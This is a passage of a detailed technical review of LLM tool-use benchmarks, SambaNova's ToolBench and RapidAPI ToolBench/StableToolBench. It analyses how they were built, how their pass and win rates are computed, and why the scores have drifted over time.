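| Tabletop | 34.3 | 7.5 | 21.9 | 13.9 | 15.2 | 16.2 |
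| Average | 49.6 | 50.2 | 49.8 | 51.7 | 35.6 | 51.6 |

Tuning raised LLaMA-30B's scores on the first four tasks by a total of 94 points and lowered its scores on Google Sheets, WebShop and Tabletop by a total of 92. These changes largely offset each other, and the model's average rose by only 0.6 points. A business would do better with the tuned model for a travel-booking assistant, but much better with the untuned one for help with spreadsheets.

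The paper's main results don't show these losses because they compare the full set of remedies with the zero-shot setting. On Google Sheets, LLaMA-30B therefore appears to improve from 0.0 to 2.9. Its score with three examples alone, 37.1, is in the appendix.

But the tuned models also had the system prompt, and the untuned ones did not, so tuning isn't responsible for the whole difference between the columns. (With the system prompt, GPT-4's average would be 71.0 instead of 68.8.) The appendix includes some tests that changed only the tuning or only the prompt, and the results differ by task.

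Tuning did hurt performance on Google Sheets, where CodeGen's score fell from 31.5 to 16.4 when SambaNova tuned it without changing the prompt. Results on Tabletop were less consistent. With the system prompt used both before and after tuning, StarCoder fell from 23.4 to 13.9, but CodeGen rose slightly, from 14.6 to 16.2.

On WebShop, the system prompt seems to have lowered the scores. Untuned LLaMA-30B scored 30.6 with three examples, but 0.0 when SambaNova added the system prompt. Tuning raised CodeGen's score from 6.6 to 17.5, but adding the system prompt as well lowered it to 3.5. With tuning and the system prompt but no examples, CodeGen scored 25.7. The system prompt, three example shopping records and the current shop page may together have been too long for models limited to 2,048 tokens, though SambaNova did not test this.

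The training data is the most likely cause of the Google Sheets result. It contained very few spreadsheet samples, and these were further from the test cases than the demonstration examples were (12.1 against 8.4 on SambaNova's complexity score). Most of the training data consisted of short, regular programs for other tools, and learning to produce those may have made models worse at working out which cell to change.

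### What made some open models better than others

In May, SambaNova also tested a wide range of models with three examples each, and Xu and colleagues drew three conclusions from the scores. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same family. Training on code helped a great deal. StarCoderBase, with 15.5 billion parameters, scored about the same as LLaMA-65B on most tasks. General instruction tuning didn't help. Dolly, an instruction-tuned version of Pythia-12B, scored 0.0 on OpenWeather, where Pythia-12B itself scored 53.0.

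Later rows on the leaderboard support the second lesson. Code Llama 13B, which Meta built by training Llama 2 further on code, beats Llama 2 13B on seven of the eight columns that make up the average. The exception is WebShop, where Code Llama scores 0.0 and Llama 2 scores 31.7.

The third lesson held up less well. The Instruct versions of Code Llama average about two to four points higher than the ordinary versions at all three sizes. The lead comes entirely from WebShop at 34B, but not at 7B or 13B. Instruction tuning in general was probably not the problem in May. The early instruction-tuned models may just have had poor training data for this kind of work.

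In September, SambaNova wrote that closed models were significantly better than open ones and named Llama 2 70B as the best open model. But Llama 2 70B averaged 61.0 on the leaderboard, ahead of the closed model gpt-3.5-turbo at 56.7. SambaNova had tested the closed models in May, so it was comparing open models from the summer with closed models from the spring.

### Later work that used the eight tasks

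A few research groups took up SambaNova's tasks and credited the right benchmark. *ToolChain* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used four of them (Home Search, Trip Booking, Google Sheets and VirtualHome) to test a search method for planning tool calls. Its program treats each possible next call as a branch of a tree and gives each call a penalty score. It keeps extending the branch with the lowest estimated total, which is the penalties so far plus a guess at those still to come. A bad call raises its branch's total, so the program can drop that branch and return to another.

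The average over the four tasks rose from 59.2 to 68.5 with GPT-3.5-turbo, and from 70.0 to 74.7 with GPT-4. The GPT-4 gain is less impressive compared with SambaNova's own results. With GPT-4, the search scored 98.0 on Home Search, 97.5 on Trip Booking and 68.6 on Google Sheets. SambaNova had already got 98.0, 99.2 and 68.6 from GPT-4 with three examples and a system prompt. The search was clearly ahead only on VirtualHome, where it scored 34.5 against SambaNova's 21.7.

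Even that comparison is uncertain. Zhuang and colleagues describe their VirtualHome score as the proportion of scripts that complete the task, but their scores for plain GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, 18.9 and 23.5, are exactly SambaNova's LCS scores. All their other scores for the plain models also match SambaNova's, although they describe a prompt with four examples and SambaNova used three. They probably copied these scores from SambaNova's paper. Their search also favours plans that share long sequences of actions with stored examples, which could raise an LCS score without improving the plans.

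In *API-BLEND*, IBM researchers Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2024) collected ten datasets for training and testing models on API calls. They included all 100 test cases from Home Search and all 120 from Trip Booking. They credit these tasks to Xu and colleagues and list the ToolLLM data separately under its own name, so readers can tell the two benchmarks apart.

Their scores are not comparable with SambaNova's, however, because Basu and colleagues did not report success rates. They compared the text of each answer with the stored one and calculated an F1 score for the function names, another for the arguments, and an LCS score for the order of the calls. A tuned Falcon-40B, an open model, got 0.95, 0.77 and 0.92 on Home Search. A model can name nearly all the right functions and still get a value wrong in many of its answers, so the 0.95 doesn't mean that Falcon-40B completed 95% of the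 searches.

The text comparison can also penalise correct calls. In one of their examples, the stored answer is `Date(3, 9, 2023)` and the model wrote `Date(year=2023, month=3, day=9)`. The script counted this as an error, although both appear to give the same date and a check that ran the code would probably accept either.

A model can be connected to *API-BLEND* without having anything to do with SambaNova's tasks. For instance, *Granite-Function Calling Model* (Abdelaziz, Basu and colleagues, 2024) describes an IBM model trained on the collection's five training sets. These don't include Home Search or Trip Booking, because *API-BLEND* uses both only for testing.

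No scores on the eight tasks have been found for any model released in 2025 or 2026. The newest models on the leaderboard are Llama 2 and Code Llama, which Meta released in July and August 2023. SambaNova's results therefore show how models compared in mid-2023, not whether today's open models still trail closed ones at using tools.

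## How was the RapidAPI ToolBench built, and what do its scores mean?

RapidAPI ToolBench is mostly training data. Qin and colleagues collected 16,464 APIs from an online marketplace, then had ChatGPT write requests for them and work out how to carry out those requests. This gave them 126,486 training examples, while the main test has 1,100 requests. ChatGPT also judges the test results. The main score, the pass rate, is easy to misread because a model can pass without giving the user what they asked for.

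### Collecting the APIs

RapidAPI is a marketplace where developers offer their APIs to other developers. It sorts the APIs into 49 broad categories, such as sports, finance and weather, and into more than 500 narrower collections, such as database APIs.

Qin's team started with 10,853 tools, which had 53,190 APIs. They first dropped every API that didn't work. They then called the others to get a sample response, and dropped those that were consistently slow or returned error messages or raw web-page code. That left 3,451 tools with 16,464 APIs, or 31% of the original APIs. Many of the marketplace's services were unreliable, and the ones that worked in 2023 might not keep working.

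For each API, the dataset includes a description, the required and optional parameters, sample code and an example response. Some responses are too long for a model's prompt, so Qin and colleagues used ChatGPT to choose which fields to delete for each API. If a response is longer than 1,024 tokens, a program removes those fields and then cuts off anything still over the limit. They report that people who checked the shortened responses found that the important information was kept.

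### Writing the instructions

ChatGPT wrote the requests, which the paper calls instructions. A program sampled a few APIs and gave ChatGPT their documentation, along with three solved examples from a pool that people had written. ChatGPT then had to write ten instructions that these APIs could fulfil and list the APIs each one needed. Each instruction was supposed to have at least 30 words, use two to five APIs, and include made-up details, such as street addresses, wherever an API required them.

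Writing requests to fit the APIs is a good way to cover thousands of them, but it also produces requests that few people would make. The prompt for generating instructions that use several tools gives an example combining NBA news, cat facts and hotels. In it, a user who wants to name a newborn cat after Kobe asks for cat facts and basketball news as inspiration, and for a hotel in downtown Houston for a party to celebrate the birth.

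There are three types of instruction:

| Type | Tools involved | How the program sampled APIs | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| I1 | One tool | Went through the tools one by one | 87,413 |
| I2 | Several tools from the same category | 2 to 5 tools, at most 3 APIs from each | 84,815 |
| I3 | Several tools from the same collection | 2 to 5 tools, at most 3 APIs from each | 25,251 |

I2 and I3 stay within a category or collection because tools drawn at random from the whole marketplace would rarely fit into one sensible request. I1 instructions involve one tool but are not necessarily simple, because the prompt given to ChatGPT rules out instructions that need only one API call. OpenBMB's data files label the same three types G1, G2 and G3.

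Qin's team removed instructions for which ChatGPT had listed an API that was not in the sample. They did not check by hand whether each of the remaining 197,479 instructions made sense or had a solution. Even the human-written examples have problems. In one, a user planning a birthday party asks for random words as themes, news about party trends, and details of local hotels. None of the four tools supplied can look up hotels, and the user doesn't name a town.

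### Searching for solutions with DFSDT

Qin's team then gave each instruction back to ChatGPT with the sampled APIs. At each step, ChatGPT wrote a short thought, the name of an API, and the values to send to it. A program made the real call on RapidAPI and added the response to the prompt. ChatGPT could end an attempt by calling one of two extra functions, "Finish with Final Answer" or "Finish by Giving Up".

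With ReAct, the model follows a single path of thoughts, calls and responses until it finishes. Qin and colleagues found that one bad call can lead to more, for example when a model keeps calling an API in the wrong way, and that ReAct explores only one of many possible routes. Even GPT-4 often failed to find a valid solution, which would have made it slow and expensive to create training data.

Their alternative, DFSDT (depth-first search-based decision tree), lets the model abandon a path and try another from an earlier point. In an invented example using functions named in the cat party prompt, the user wants a cat fact and a hotel in downtown Houston.

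```
Start
└─ 1. Get a random fact about cats → returns a fact
   ├─ 2. properties/list → returns an error
   │  └─ 3. Finish by Giving Up
   └─ 4. locations/v3/search → returns hotels in Houston
      └─ 5. Finish with Final Answer
```

With ReAct, the model would take steps 1, 2 and 3 and fail, or might keep repeating step 2 with small changes. With DFSDT, giving up at step 3 ends only that branch. The search returns to the point after step 1, where the cat fact is already available. The program shows the model its previous call from that point and tells it to try something different. The model then calls the other hotel function, gets a list of hotels, and answers the user.

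The search is depth-first, meaning the model follows one branch to its end before starting the next. A breadth-first search would develop many branches at once, which would take more computation to find just one working path.

A standard depth-first search would also generate several options at each step and rank them before choosing one. Ranking n options with a language model takes roughly n log n comparisons, and each comparison costs money. Qin and colleagues noticed that the first option ChatGPT generated usually ranked highest, so they skipped the ranking. DFSDT therefore costs more than ReAct only when the model gives up on a path and tries another. Otherwise, the two methods make exactly the same calls.

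The search can go back to an earlier point in the prompt, but it can't undo what an API has already done. This would matter if an abandoned call had sent an email or placed an order, but not if it had only searched for hotels. For this reason, SambaNova scored only a model's top output.

Before creating the full dataset, Qin's team used ChatGPT to compare DFSDT with ReAct. Because DFSDT makes more calls, for a fairer comparison they also ran ReAct repeatedly until its total cost matched DFSDT's. An instruction counted as passed if any of these ReAct attempts found a valid solution.

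| Method | I1 | I2 | I3 | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 37.8 | 40.6 | 27.6 | 35.3 |
| Repeated ReAct at equal cost | 49.4 | 49.4 | 34.6 | 44.5 |
| DFSDT | 58.0 | 70.6 | 62.8 | 63.8 |

Extra attempts account for about 9 of the 28.5 points that DFSDT gained over ReAct. The rest seem to come from the way DFSDT searches. It keeps the steps that worked and shows the model which choices it has already tried, while each new ReAct attempt starts over. The advantage over repeated ReAct was 8.6 points on I1 and 28.2 on I3, so the search helped most when an instruction involved several tools. The rules for awarding a pass may also favour DFSDT, as the section on ToolEval explains.

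Qin's team ran DFSDT on all the instructions and kept only the solution paths that passed. This left 126,486 instruction-solution pairs, about 64% of the initial number of instructions. The pairs involve 469,585 real API calls, an average of 3.7 per pair. Earlier in August 2023, the dataset had 12,657 pairs.

### Errors in the training data

A path that passed may still be a poor training example. In *Quality Matters*, Iskander, Cohen and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT check about 125,000 of the training examples for six kinds of error. It found at least one error in 47.3% of the instructions and 74.4% of the call sequences. Only 16% of the examples had no error in either part.

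Some instructions leave out necessary details, such as one that asks for the films of "a famous actor" without naming the actor. Others cannot be solved with the APIs supplied. One asks for a temporary email address to be created, but the two available functions can only list domains and fetch a message.

Wrong values were the most common problem in the call sequences, at 47.9%. In one example, the user asks for the weather in "a specific location" but doesn't say where, and the stored call uses San Francisco. A model trained on this may learn to make up a city when it should ask for one.

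These percentages are probably somewhat too high. Iskander and colleagues compared ChatGPT's checks with human checks on 50 examples. In that sample, 72% of the instructions ChatGPT flagged had an error, and it caught 90% of the faulty ones. If those rates hold for the whole dataset, about 38% of the instructions are faulty. The same calculation for call sequences gives about 66%. The errors also include unnecessary calls, which waste time but may still lead to the right answer.

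Even with these corrections, the training data has many errors, and they measurably affect the models trained on it. Models that Iskander's team trained on a much smaller set of better examples did as well as or better than models trained on the full data.

### How ToolEval decides what counts as a pass

SambaNova could store a correct answer for each test case because its tasks involve few tools and narrow goals. Qin's team decided this was not feasible for RapidAPI ToolBench because the services change over time and an instruction may have countless valid solutions. A request for party ideas, for instance, has no single right answer. The team therefore built ToolEval, which uses ChatGPT to judge a model's solution path.

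The judge first has to decide whether the instruction is solvable. It counts as solvable if, for example, at least one of the supplied tools could help. It is unsolvable if all the APIs are irrelevant or the user has given invalid information, such as a bad email address. The verdict then depends on how the model ended its attempt. The paper's appendix sets out these rules:

| Instruction | Model's last step | Result | Verdict |
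|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable | Final answer | Fully resolves the instruction | Pass |
| Solvable | Final answer | Incomplete or a refusal, although the APIs returned valid information | Fail |
| Solvable | Final answer | Doesn't resolve the instruction, but the model tried all the APIs and got nothing valid | Pass |
| Solvable | Final answer | Impossible to tell from the answer | Unsure |
| Solvable | Giving up | Model tried all the APIs extensively and got nothing helpful | Pass |
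| Solvable | Giving up | Model called only a few APIs, or got valid information | Fail |
| Unsolvable | Final answer | Resolves the instruction after all | Pass |
| Unsolvable | Final answer | A refusal | Pass |
| Unsolvable | Final answer | A made-up claim of success | Fail |
| Unsolvable | Giving up | No result | Pass |

ChatGPT judges each path at least four times, and the majority verdict counts.

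Six of the ten rules lead to a pass, but the user gets what they asked for in only two of them. This makes sense because a model shouldn't lose points when a hotel service is down, and telling the user that a request is impossible is better than making up a hotel. But a model with a 65% pass rate may have completed fewer than 65% of the instructions, since some of its passes may be for reasonable failures.

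The actual calculation seems to have been simpler than the written rules. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that any answer passes if the judge calls the instruction unsolvable, whereas a made-up claim of success would fail under the appendix's rules. Guo's team also found that when the judge is unsure about an answer to a solvable instruction, the program passes or fails it at random.

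Du, Wei and Zhang (2024), in *AnyTool*, write the pass rate R as a formula:

R = (non-solvable + solved) / (non-solvable + solved + unsolved)

Suppose the judge labels 30 of 100 instructions non-solvable and marks 35 of the other 70 as solved. The pass rate is (30 + 35) / 100 = 65%, although the model solved only half of the solvable instructions.

Unsolvable instructions can greatly inflate the pass rate if the system being tested also selects the APIs. When Du and colleagues picked APIs at random for each instruction and used GPT-4 as the judge, the pass rate was 99.0%, because the APIs were irrelevant and nearly all the instructions therefore counted as non-solvable. A retriever that finds useless APIs can thus raise a score. Most of the 2023 results don't have this particular problem, since Qin's team supplied the relevant APIs, but unsolvable instructions could still add to the pass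 rate.

They could also exaggerate the benefit of DFSDT. In February 2024, Guo and colleagues ran ChatGPT on the same 200 instructions three times with a single-path method and three times with depth-first search. The average pass rate rose from 34.0% to 50.7% with depth-first search. But the number of answers the judge counted as solved rose only from about 18 to about 20, while the number of instructions it called unsolvable rose from 31 to 60, even though the instructions were identical.

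Many of the APIs had stopped working by then, so this doesn't show that the 2023 gains came from the same source. Guo's team also got better results with depth-first search on instructions they had selected as solvable, with GPT-4 as the judge. On those, ChatGPT scored 63.0 with the search and 46.6 without it. The search probably does help, but the original pass rate is a poor measure of how much.

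### Agreement with human judges

To check ToolEval, Qin and colleagues had human annotators judge solutions to 300 test instructions for each method they compared. The annotators and ChatGPT agreed on 87.1% of the pass verdicts. If the annotators passed about as many solutions as ToolEval did, a judge that passed everything would agree with them only about two-thirds of the time.

An error in about one verdict in eight is large compared with some of the gaps between models. The human check of pass verdicts covered only ChatGPT, GPT-4 and ToolLLaMA, all with DFSDT, so it doesn't show whether the judge was equally reliable for Claude-2 or text-davinci-003. On the project's website, OpenBMB warns that the automatic judge can be wrong and that ToolEval is not a comprehensive test of a method's abilities.

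### What the win rate adds

A pass doesn't show how good a solution is, so ToolEval also has a win rate. It compares each solution with one from ChatGPT using ReAct. If only one of the two passed, that one wins. If both passed or both failed, the judge picks the better one using six criteria:

- how much of the necessary information the answer contains
- how accurately it describes what the model did
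- how well it explains any failure
- how many intermediate goals the model reached
- how many potentially useful APIs it tried
- how few calls it repeated, if both solutions used the same number of APIs

A tie counts as half a win. ChatGPT with DFSDT won 56.9% of its comparisons and tied 14.7%, which gives a win rate of 64.3%. A win rate of 50% means a model did about as well as ChatGPT with ReAct.

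Because the judge also compares failed attempts, a model can have a fairly high win rate while passing few instructions. Claude-2 with ReAct passed 6.8% of the instructions but had a win rate of 34.4%. The criterion about trying more APIs may also favour DFSDT, which gives a model more chances to try them.

People and ChatGPT agreed on 80.3% of these comparisons. Human experts often disagreed with each other too. Some preferred a short path to the answer, while others preferred one that checked the information with several APIs. Part of the disagreement is about what makes a solution good, so a better judge wouldn't remove it.

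### The six test sets

Qin's team held back some instructions to test models, and divided them by type and by how much they differ from the training data. "Inst." means new instructions for tools in the training data. "Tool" means new tools from a category in the training data, and "Cat." means new tools from a category that the training data doesn't cover.

| Test set | Type of instruction | New to the trained model | Instructions | Later found solvable by Guo and colleagues |
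|---|---|---|---|---|
| I1-Inst. | One tool | Instructions | 200 | 163 |
| I1-Tool | One tool | Tools | 200 | 158 |
| I1-Cat. | One tool | Tools and category | 200 | 153 |
| I2-Inst. | Several tools, same category | Instructions | 200 | 106 |
| I2-Cat. | Several tools, same category | Tools and category | 200 | 124 |
| I3-Inst. | Several tools, same collection | Instructions | 100 | 61 |
| Total | | | 1,100 | 765 |

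The last column comes from Guo's team, which had three newer language models decide whether each test instruction was solvable. By that standard, 30% had no reliable solution.

OpenBMB also released a separate test for retrievers, which researchers still use. *ToolOmni* (2026) lists 1,587 instructions for it, so a paper that gives this number is describing a test of finding APIs, not of using them. *ToolGate* (2026) accurately describes RapidAPI ToolBench as a dataset for both tuning and evaluation, although the main test has 1,100 instructions, fewer than one for every hundred training pairs.

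In most of the 2023 tests, Qin's team gave the model the APIs that ChatGPT had used to write the instruction, so it did not have to search through all 16,464. For instructions with several tools, it received at most 15 APIs. The model still had to choose among them, call them in a useful order and fill in the right values. But most of the published scores don't measure whether it could find the right API in a large marketplace.

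### The 2023 results

Qin's team used the training data to fine-tune LLaMA-2 7B and called the result ToolLLaMA. LLaMA-2 could handle only 4,096 tokens at a time, too few for long API responses, so they extended the limit to 8,192. They compared ToolLLaMA with closed models and with Vicuna and Alpaca, two versions of LLaMA tuned for general conversation.

| Model | Pass rate, ReAct | Pass rate, DFSDT | Win rate, ReAct | Win rate, DFSDT |
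|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 57.2 | 71.1 | 64.4 | 70.4 |
| ToolLLaMA | 29.0 | 66.7 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| ChatGPT | 40.2 | 64.8 | reference | 64.3 |
| text-davinci-003 | 16.5 | 43.1 | 33.2 | 46.3 |
| Claude-2 | 6.8 | 22.6 | 34.4 | 43.5 |
| Vicuna | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Alpaca | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The figures are simple averages over the six test sets, so each of the 100 instructions in I3-Inst. counts twice as much as an instruction in the other sets.

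The method affected the pass rate about as much as the model did. ChatGPT with DFSDT had a pass rate of 64.8%, compared with 57.2% for GPT-4 with ReAct. Switching from ReAct to DFSDT helped ToolLLaMA the most, raising its pass rate by 37.7 points. With ReAct, ToolLLaMA was 11 points behind ChatGPT, so the claim that the two models are roughly equal holds only with DFSDT.

ToolLLaMA's 1.9-point lead over ChatGPT is too small to show that it was better. With 1,100 instructions per model, a gap of that size could be due to chance, even if the judge made no mistakes. ChatGPT also had the higher win rate. Still, coming this close to ChatGPT is impressive for a model with 7 billion parameters that was trained on ChatGPT's output. One possible reason is that ToolLLaMA learned only from ChatGPT's successful attempts.

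ChatGPT wrote the instructions, produced the training solutions and judged the results. This could favour ChatGPT and a model trained to imitate it. The tests don't measure the size of any such effect, but the possibility is a reason to be careful with Claude-2's low score.

Vicuna and Alpaca passed nothing, even though Qin's team worked hard on their prompts. A model can pass an unsolvable instruction just by giving up, so the two models probably couldn't write calls in the required format, including the call that ends an attempt. If so, general conversation training was not enough for this setup, but the zeros don't measure how well the models could have chosen APIs in a simpler format.

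The leading models also did better on some supposedly harder instructions. With DFSDT, GPT-4, ToolLLaMA and ChatGPT passed 75% to 79.5% of I2-Inst., but 54.5% to 60% of I1-Inst., which needs only one tool. In Guo's later check, I2-Inst. had the lowest share of solvable instructions, at 53%. Passes for unsolvable instructions may explain part of the difference, but they can't easily explain all of it, because ChatGPT with ReAct scored about the same on both sets (42.5% on I2-Inst. and 41.5% on I1-Inst.).

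### Results with a retriever

Qin's team also tested ToolLLaMA in a more realistic setting, without supplying the relevant APIs. To find them, the team trained a retriever that turns each instruction and API description into a list of numbers and picks the APIs whose lists are closest to the instruction's. They trained it on the APIs that ChatGPT had listed for each instruction.

ToolLLM evaluates its API retriever with NDCG, a score that is higher when the relevant APIs are near the top of the list. For the top five results, the retriever scored 84.9 out of 100, compared with 45.4 for a general-purpose OpenAI retriever and 17.0 for BM25, the word-matching method that SambaNova used.

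With the retriever's top five APIs, ToolLLaMA passed 67.3% of the instructions, slightly more than the 66.7% it passed with the APIs supplied. Qin and colleagues conclude that the retriever often found better APIs than the original ones. This may be true in some cases, since many services on RapidAPI do similar things. But a difference of 0.6 points is very weak evidence, and irrelevant APIs can also raise the pass rate. When Du and colleagues kept only solvable instructions and gave no credit for failures, ToolLLaMA scored 25.6% with the APIs supplied and 22.9% with the retriever. (Both scores are much lower than in 2023, partly because of the stricter scoring and changes to the APIs.)

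The last test used APIBench, the third group's benchmark, in which a model has to write code that loads a suitable machine-learning model. Qin's team compared ToolLLaMA, which had not been trained on any APIBench data, with Gorilla, which had been trained specifically for APIBench. They measured how often the generated code had the same structure as a correct call. ToolLLaMA scored higher than both versions of Gorilla on two of the benchmark's three parts.

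But in that comparison ToolLLaMA used Qin's retriever, while Gorilla used BM25. When both models got the correct API in the prompt, the better version of Gorilla beat ToolLLaMA on all three parts, by 0.5, 7.1 and 5.5 points. ToolLLaMA could clearly use unfamiliar APIs, but its wins over Gorilla may have come mainly from the better retriever.

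## Have the RapidAPI ToolBench's scores stayed comparable over time?

The scores have not stayed comparable. In 2024, Guo and colleagues gave ToolLLaMA a score of 46.6% on the benchmark's solvable instructions. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gave the same model 22.9%, with the same metric and search method. The score fell because the team had replaced both the software that responds to the model's API calls and the language model that judges its answers.

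### APIs that stopped working

RapidAPI ToolBench originally sent each call to a live service, which its developer could later change, restrict or shut down.

Guo and colleagues tested how many APIs still worked by having GPT-4 Turbo write calls to them. Only 44.4% of the calls succeeded. Most of the others failed because the API was unavailable, and some because it needed an authorisation that the benchmark's shared key didn't provide. The failure rate slightly overstates the decay, since some calls failed because of errors in the team's processing of the documentation, which they later fixed.

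The team also deliberately broke a random 10%, 20% or 50% of the working tools by making them return a message that the API had found nothing useful. Scores on the I1-Inst. test set dropped sharply as the share of broken tools rose.

In reruns with the original settings, ChatGPT and ToolLLaMA both scored lower on I1-Inst. than in the 2023 paper, with either search method. ChatGPT with ReAct passed 41.5% of the instructions in 2023, but only 33.0%, 31.5% and 37.5% in three runs in February 2024.

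Broken APIs can lower the original pass rate by causing tasks to fail, but they can also raise it, because ToolEval counts reasonable failures as passes.

### Unstable verdicts

The judge, a version of GPT-3.5, was unreliable too. Across the team's six runs in February 2024, the number of instructions it classified as unsolvable ranged from 23 to 68 out of the same 200, and the pass rate changed with it. Three identical runs with depth-first search scored 50.5%, 46.5% and 55.0%. This 8.5-point spread is larger than GPT-4's lead over ChatGPT in the 2023 results with DFSDT.

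The win rate was no steadier. One depth-first run had a win rate of 48.0% against a single-path run, meaning that the judge slightly preferred the single-path run. Yet the depth-first run's pass rate was 13.5 points higher.

Guo and colleagues then had three people label a sample of cases and checked how often two possible judges were right.

| Decision | Cases | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
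| Is the instruction solvable? | 100 | 65% | 80% |
| Does the answer solve it? | 50 | 68% | 74% |
| Which of two answers is better? | 50 | 56% | 78% |

When GPT-3.5 had to choose between two answers, it did little better than chance. These figures are far below the 87.1% and 80.3% agreement with humans that Qin and colleagues reported for ToolEval. The two checks used different cases, and ToolEval uses a majority vote, so the results don't directly contradict each other. GPT-4's advantage in deciding whether an answer solves the instruction is only three cases out of 50. The evidence for switching to GPT-4 is stronger for the other two decisions.

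OpenBMB had already revised ToolEval in September 2023. Guo's team tested what they call "ToolEval2", which appears to be the revised version, so the revision evidently didn't solve these problems. Because of the revision, a pass rate from August 2023 may not be comparable with a later one. No test of both versions on the same answers has turned up, so it isn't clear how much the revision changed the scores.

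### StableToolBench's virtual API server

Guo's team built StableToolBench to deal with both the broken APIs and the unreliable judge. It keeps the instructions from RapidAPI ToolBench but puts a "virtual API server" between the model and the marketplace. The server handles each call as follows:

1. It looks for a stored response to exactly the same call, with the same category, tool, API and values.
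2. If it has none, it sends the call to the real API.
3. If the real API fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a response, using the API's documentation and up to five stored real calls as examples.
4. The server stores the new response for next time.

Suppose a model calls an API for today's weather in New York. If an earlier model made exactly the same call, the server returns the old weather report. If the next model writes "NYC" instead, the server finds no match and tries the real service. If that service has closed, GPT-4 Turbo makes up a plausible temperature. Guo and colleagues accept this because they want simulated responses to be reasonable, not necessarily true. The benchmark can still test whether a model chooses a suitable API, fills in the right values and uses the response, but an instruction counted as "solved" may have a false answer.

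Three people compared real and simulated responses for 70 APIs and could not reliably tell which were real. In a separate check of 50 simulated responses, a human evaluator found that 90% reasonably followed the API documentation.

By February 2024, the server had 164,980 stored responses. These covered about 97% of calls from the ChatGPT and GPT-4 versions whose earlier runs had helped to fill the server, and between 76% and 91% of calls from newer versions. The responses from the original training and test data alone covered less than 12% of calls from every model. The server's stability therefore depends on models repeating calls that earlier models made. A new model that writes its calls differently will rely more on the simulator.

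The server protected scores from broken APIs. When the team repeated their earlier experiment using the server, disabling half of the chosen tools did not significantly change the scores.

### Solvable pass rate and solvable win rate

StableToolBench uses only the 765 test instructions that Guo's team found solvable. An instruction was kept if "more than two" of three models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Claude 2) rated it solvable, which, read literally, means all three had to agree. The judge no longer decides in every run whether an instruction is solvable, which removes the largest source of variation in the original pass rate. Some unsolvable instructions probably remain, and some solvable ones were probably dropped, since the human check found that the three models were right only 71% to 82% of the time.

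The judge, now GPT-4 Turbo, only has to decide whether each answer solves its instruction:

Solvable pass rate = (solved + 0.5 × unsure) / number of solvable instructions

An unsure answer earns half a point, so a model with 50 solved, 10 unsure and 40 unsolved answers scores (50 + 5) / 100 = 55%. The paper's text instead gives the half point to unsolved answers and nothing to unsure ones. That is almost certainly a slip, because a clear failure would then earn more than a doubtful answer.

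The solvable win rate works much like ToolEval's win rate, but GPT-4 Turbo is the judge. The 2024 paper used ChatGPT with a single path as the opponent. Later papers have used other opponents, so their win rates aren't comparable even when the metric has the same name.

The solvable pass rate does not count reasonable failures as passes, so it is stricter than the original pass rate. ToolLLaMA's scores of 66.7% in 2023 and 46.6% in 2024 therefore do not show that its performance fell by 20 points.

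Fixing the list of instructions didn't make the judge stable either. While testing different settings for the API simulator, Guo and colleagues got scores of 69.7% to 71.4% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 with depth-first search. In their main results, from May 2024, the same version scored 58.5%. ChatGPT's score fell less, from a range of 67.4% to 69.3% down to 63.0%, which put it ahead of GPT-4.

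The paper doesn't explain the difference. The simulator is an unlikely cause, because changing its settings moved scores by only about four points at most. The judge is a more likely cause, because the main results used an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, while the simulator tests seem to have used an earlier preview version. Two scores may therefore not be comparable even if both were judged by GPT-4 Turbo, unless the version was also the same.

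### The MirrorAPI version

In 2024, Guo's team warned that upgrades to GPT-4 could change the simulated responses, and said that a trained open model would be the best solution. In 2025 the team released one called MirrorAPI, a version of the open model Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on 95,272 pairs of API requests and responses. The team spent most of its effort on real calls to RapidAPI, though GPT-4o also generated some of the pairs.

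Guo and colleagues compared MirrorAPI's responses with real ones using BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share. For APIs in the training data, MirrorAPI scored 74 to 86 out of 100, while GPT-4o scored 10 to 15. MirrorAPI was much less accurate for APIs it had not seen, scoring 35.6 on successful calls, compared with 13.4 for GPT-4o. For StableToolBench, the team trained MirrorAPI further on about 110,000 stored calls and named the result MirrorAPI-Cache.

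They also tested whether models would get the same scores with simulated APIs as with real ones. Many of the APIs needed for the original test instructions no longer existed, so they generated new instructions and kept 158 for which the APIs still worked. Models scored about the same with MirrorAPI as with the real services, but considerably lower when GPT-4o simulated them.

This raises some doubt about the 2024 scores, which also relied on responses from a general GPT-4 model whenever a call had no stored response and the real API failed. The server gave that model examples of real calls when it had any, so the model's responses may have been closer to the real ones than GPT-4o's were.

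The 2025 paper also introduced a metric called final answer completeness, in which a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B judges whether an answer fully deals with the instruction. It agreed with two human annotators on 88.3% of a small sample of 77 cases. Anyone can keep a copy of this judge and use it unchanged for years, unlike a model that OpenAI can withdraw. However, it is given only the instruction and the final answer, not the API calls, so it can't check whether the tested model made the answer up.

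### Why ToolLLaMA's score halved

The two papers by Guo's team make it possible to see what changed between ToolLLaMA's scores of 46.6% and 22.9%.

| | 2024 paper | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Model | ToolLLaMA-v2 | ToolLLaMA-v2 |
| Search method | Depth-first | Depth-first |
| Test sets | All six, solvable instructions only | All six, solvable instructions only |
| Source of API responses | Stored responses, real APIs, then GPT-4 Turbo | MirrorAPI-Cache |
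| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 version | GPT-4o |
| Solvable pass rate | 46.6% | 22.9% |

The 2025 average also seems to be miscalculated, since the six scores behind it average 24.0%. This accounts for only about one point of the difference.

The team changed the API responses and the judge together, so nobody can say exactly how much each affected the scores. The second metric in the 2025 paper suggests that the judge mattered a great deal. For the same ToolLLaMA set-up, the Llama judge gave 37.5% for final answer completeness, almost 15 points more than the solvable pass rate from GPT-4o. The two judges also had different instructions and saw different information, so the gap may reflect those differences as well as the choice of model.

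Other models' scores were low too. In the 2025 paper, GPT-4o scored 32.0% with a single path, compared with 46.6% for the much older ChatGPT in 2024. GPT-4o is very unlikely to have been worse at using tools, so a harder test or a stricter judge is a far better explanation.

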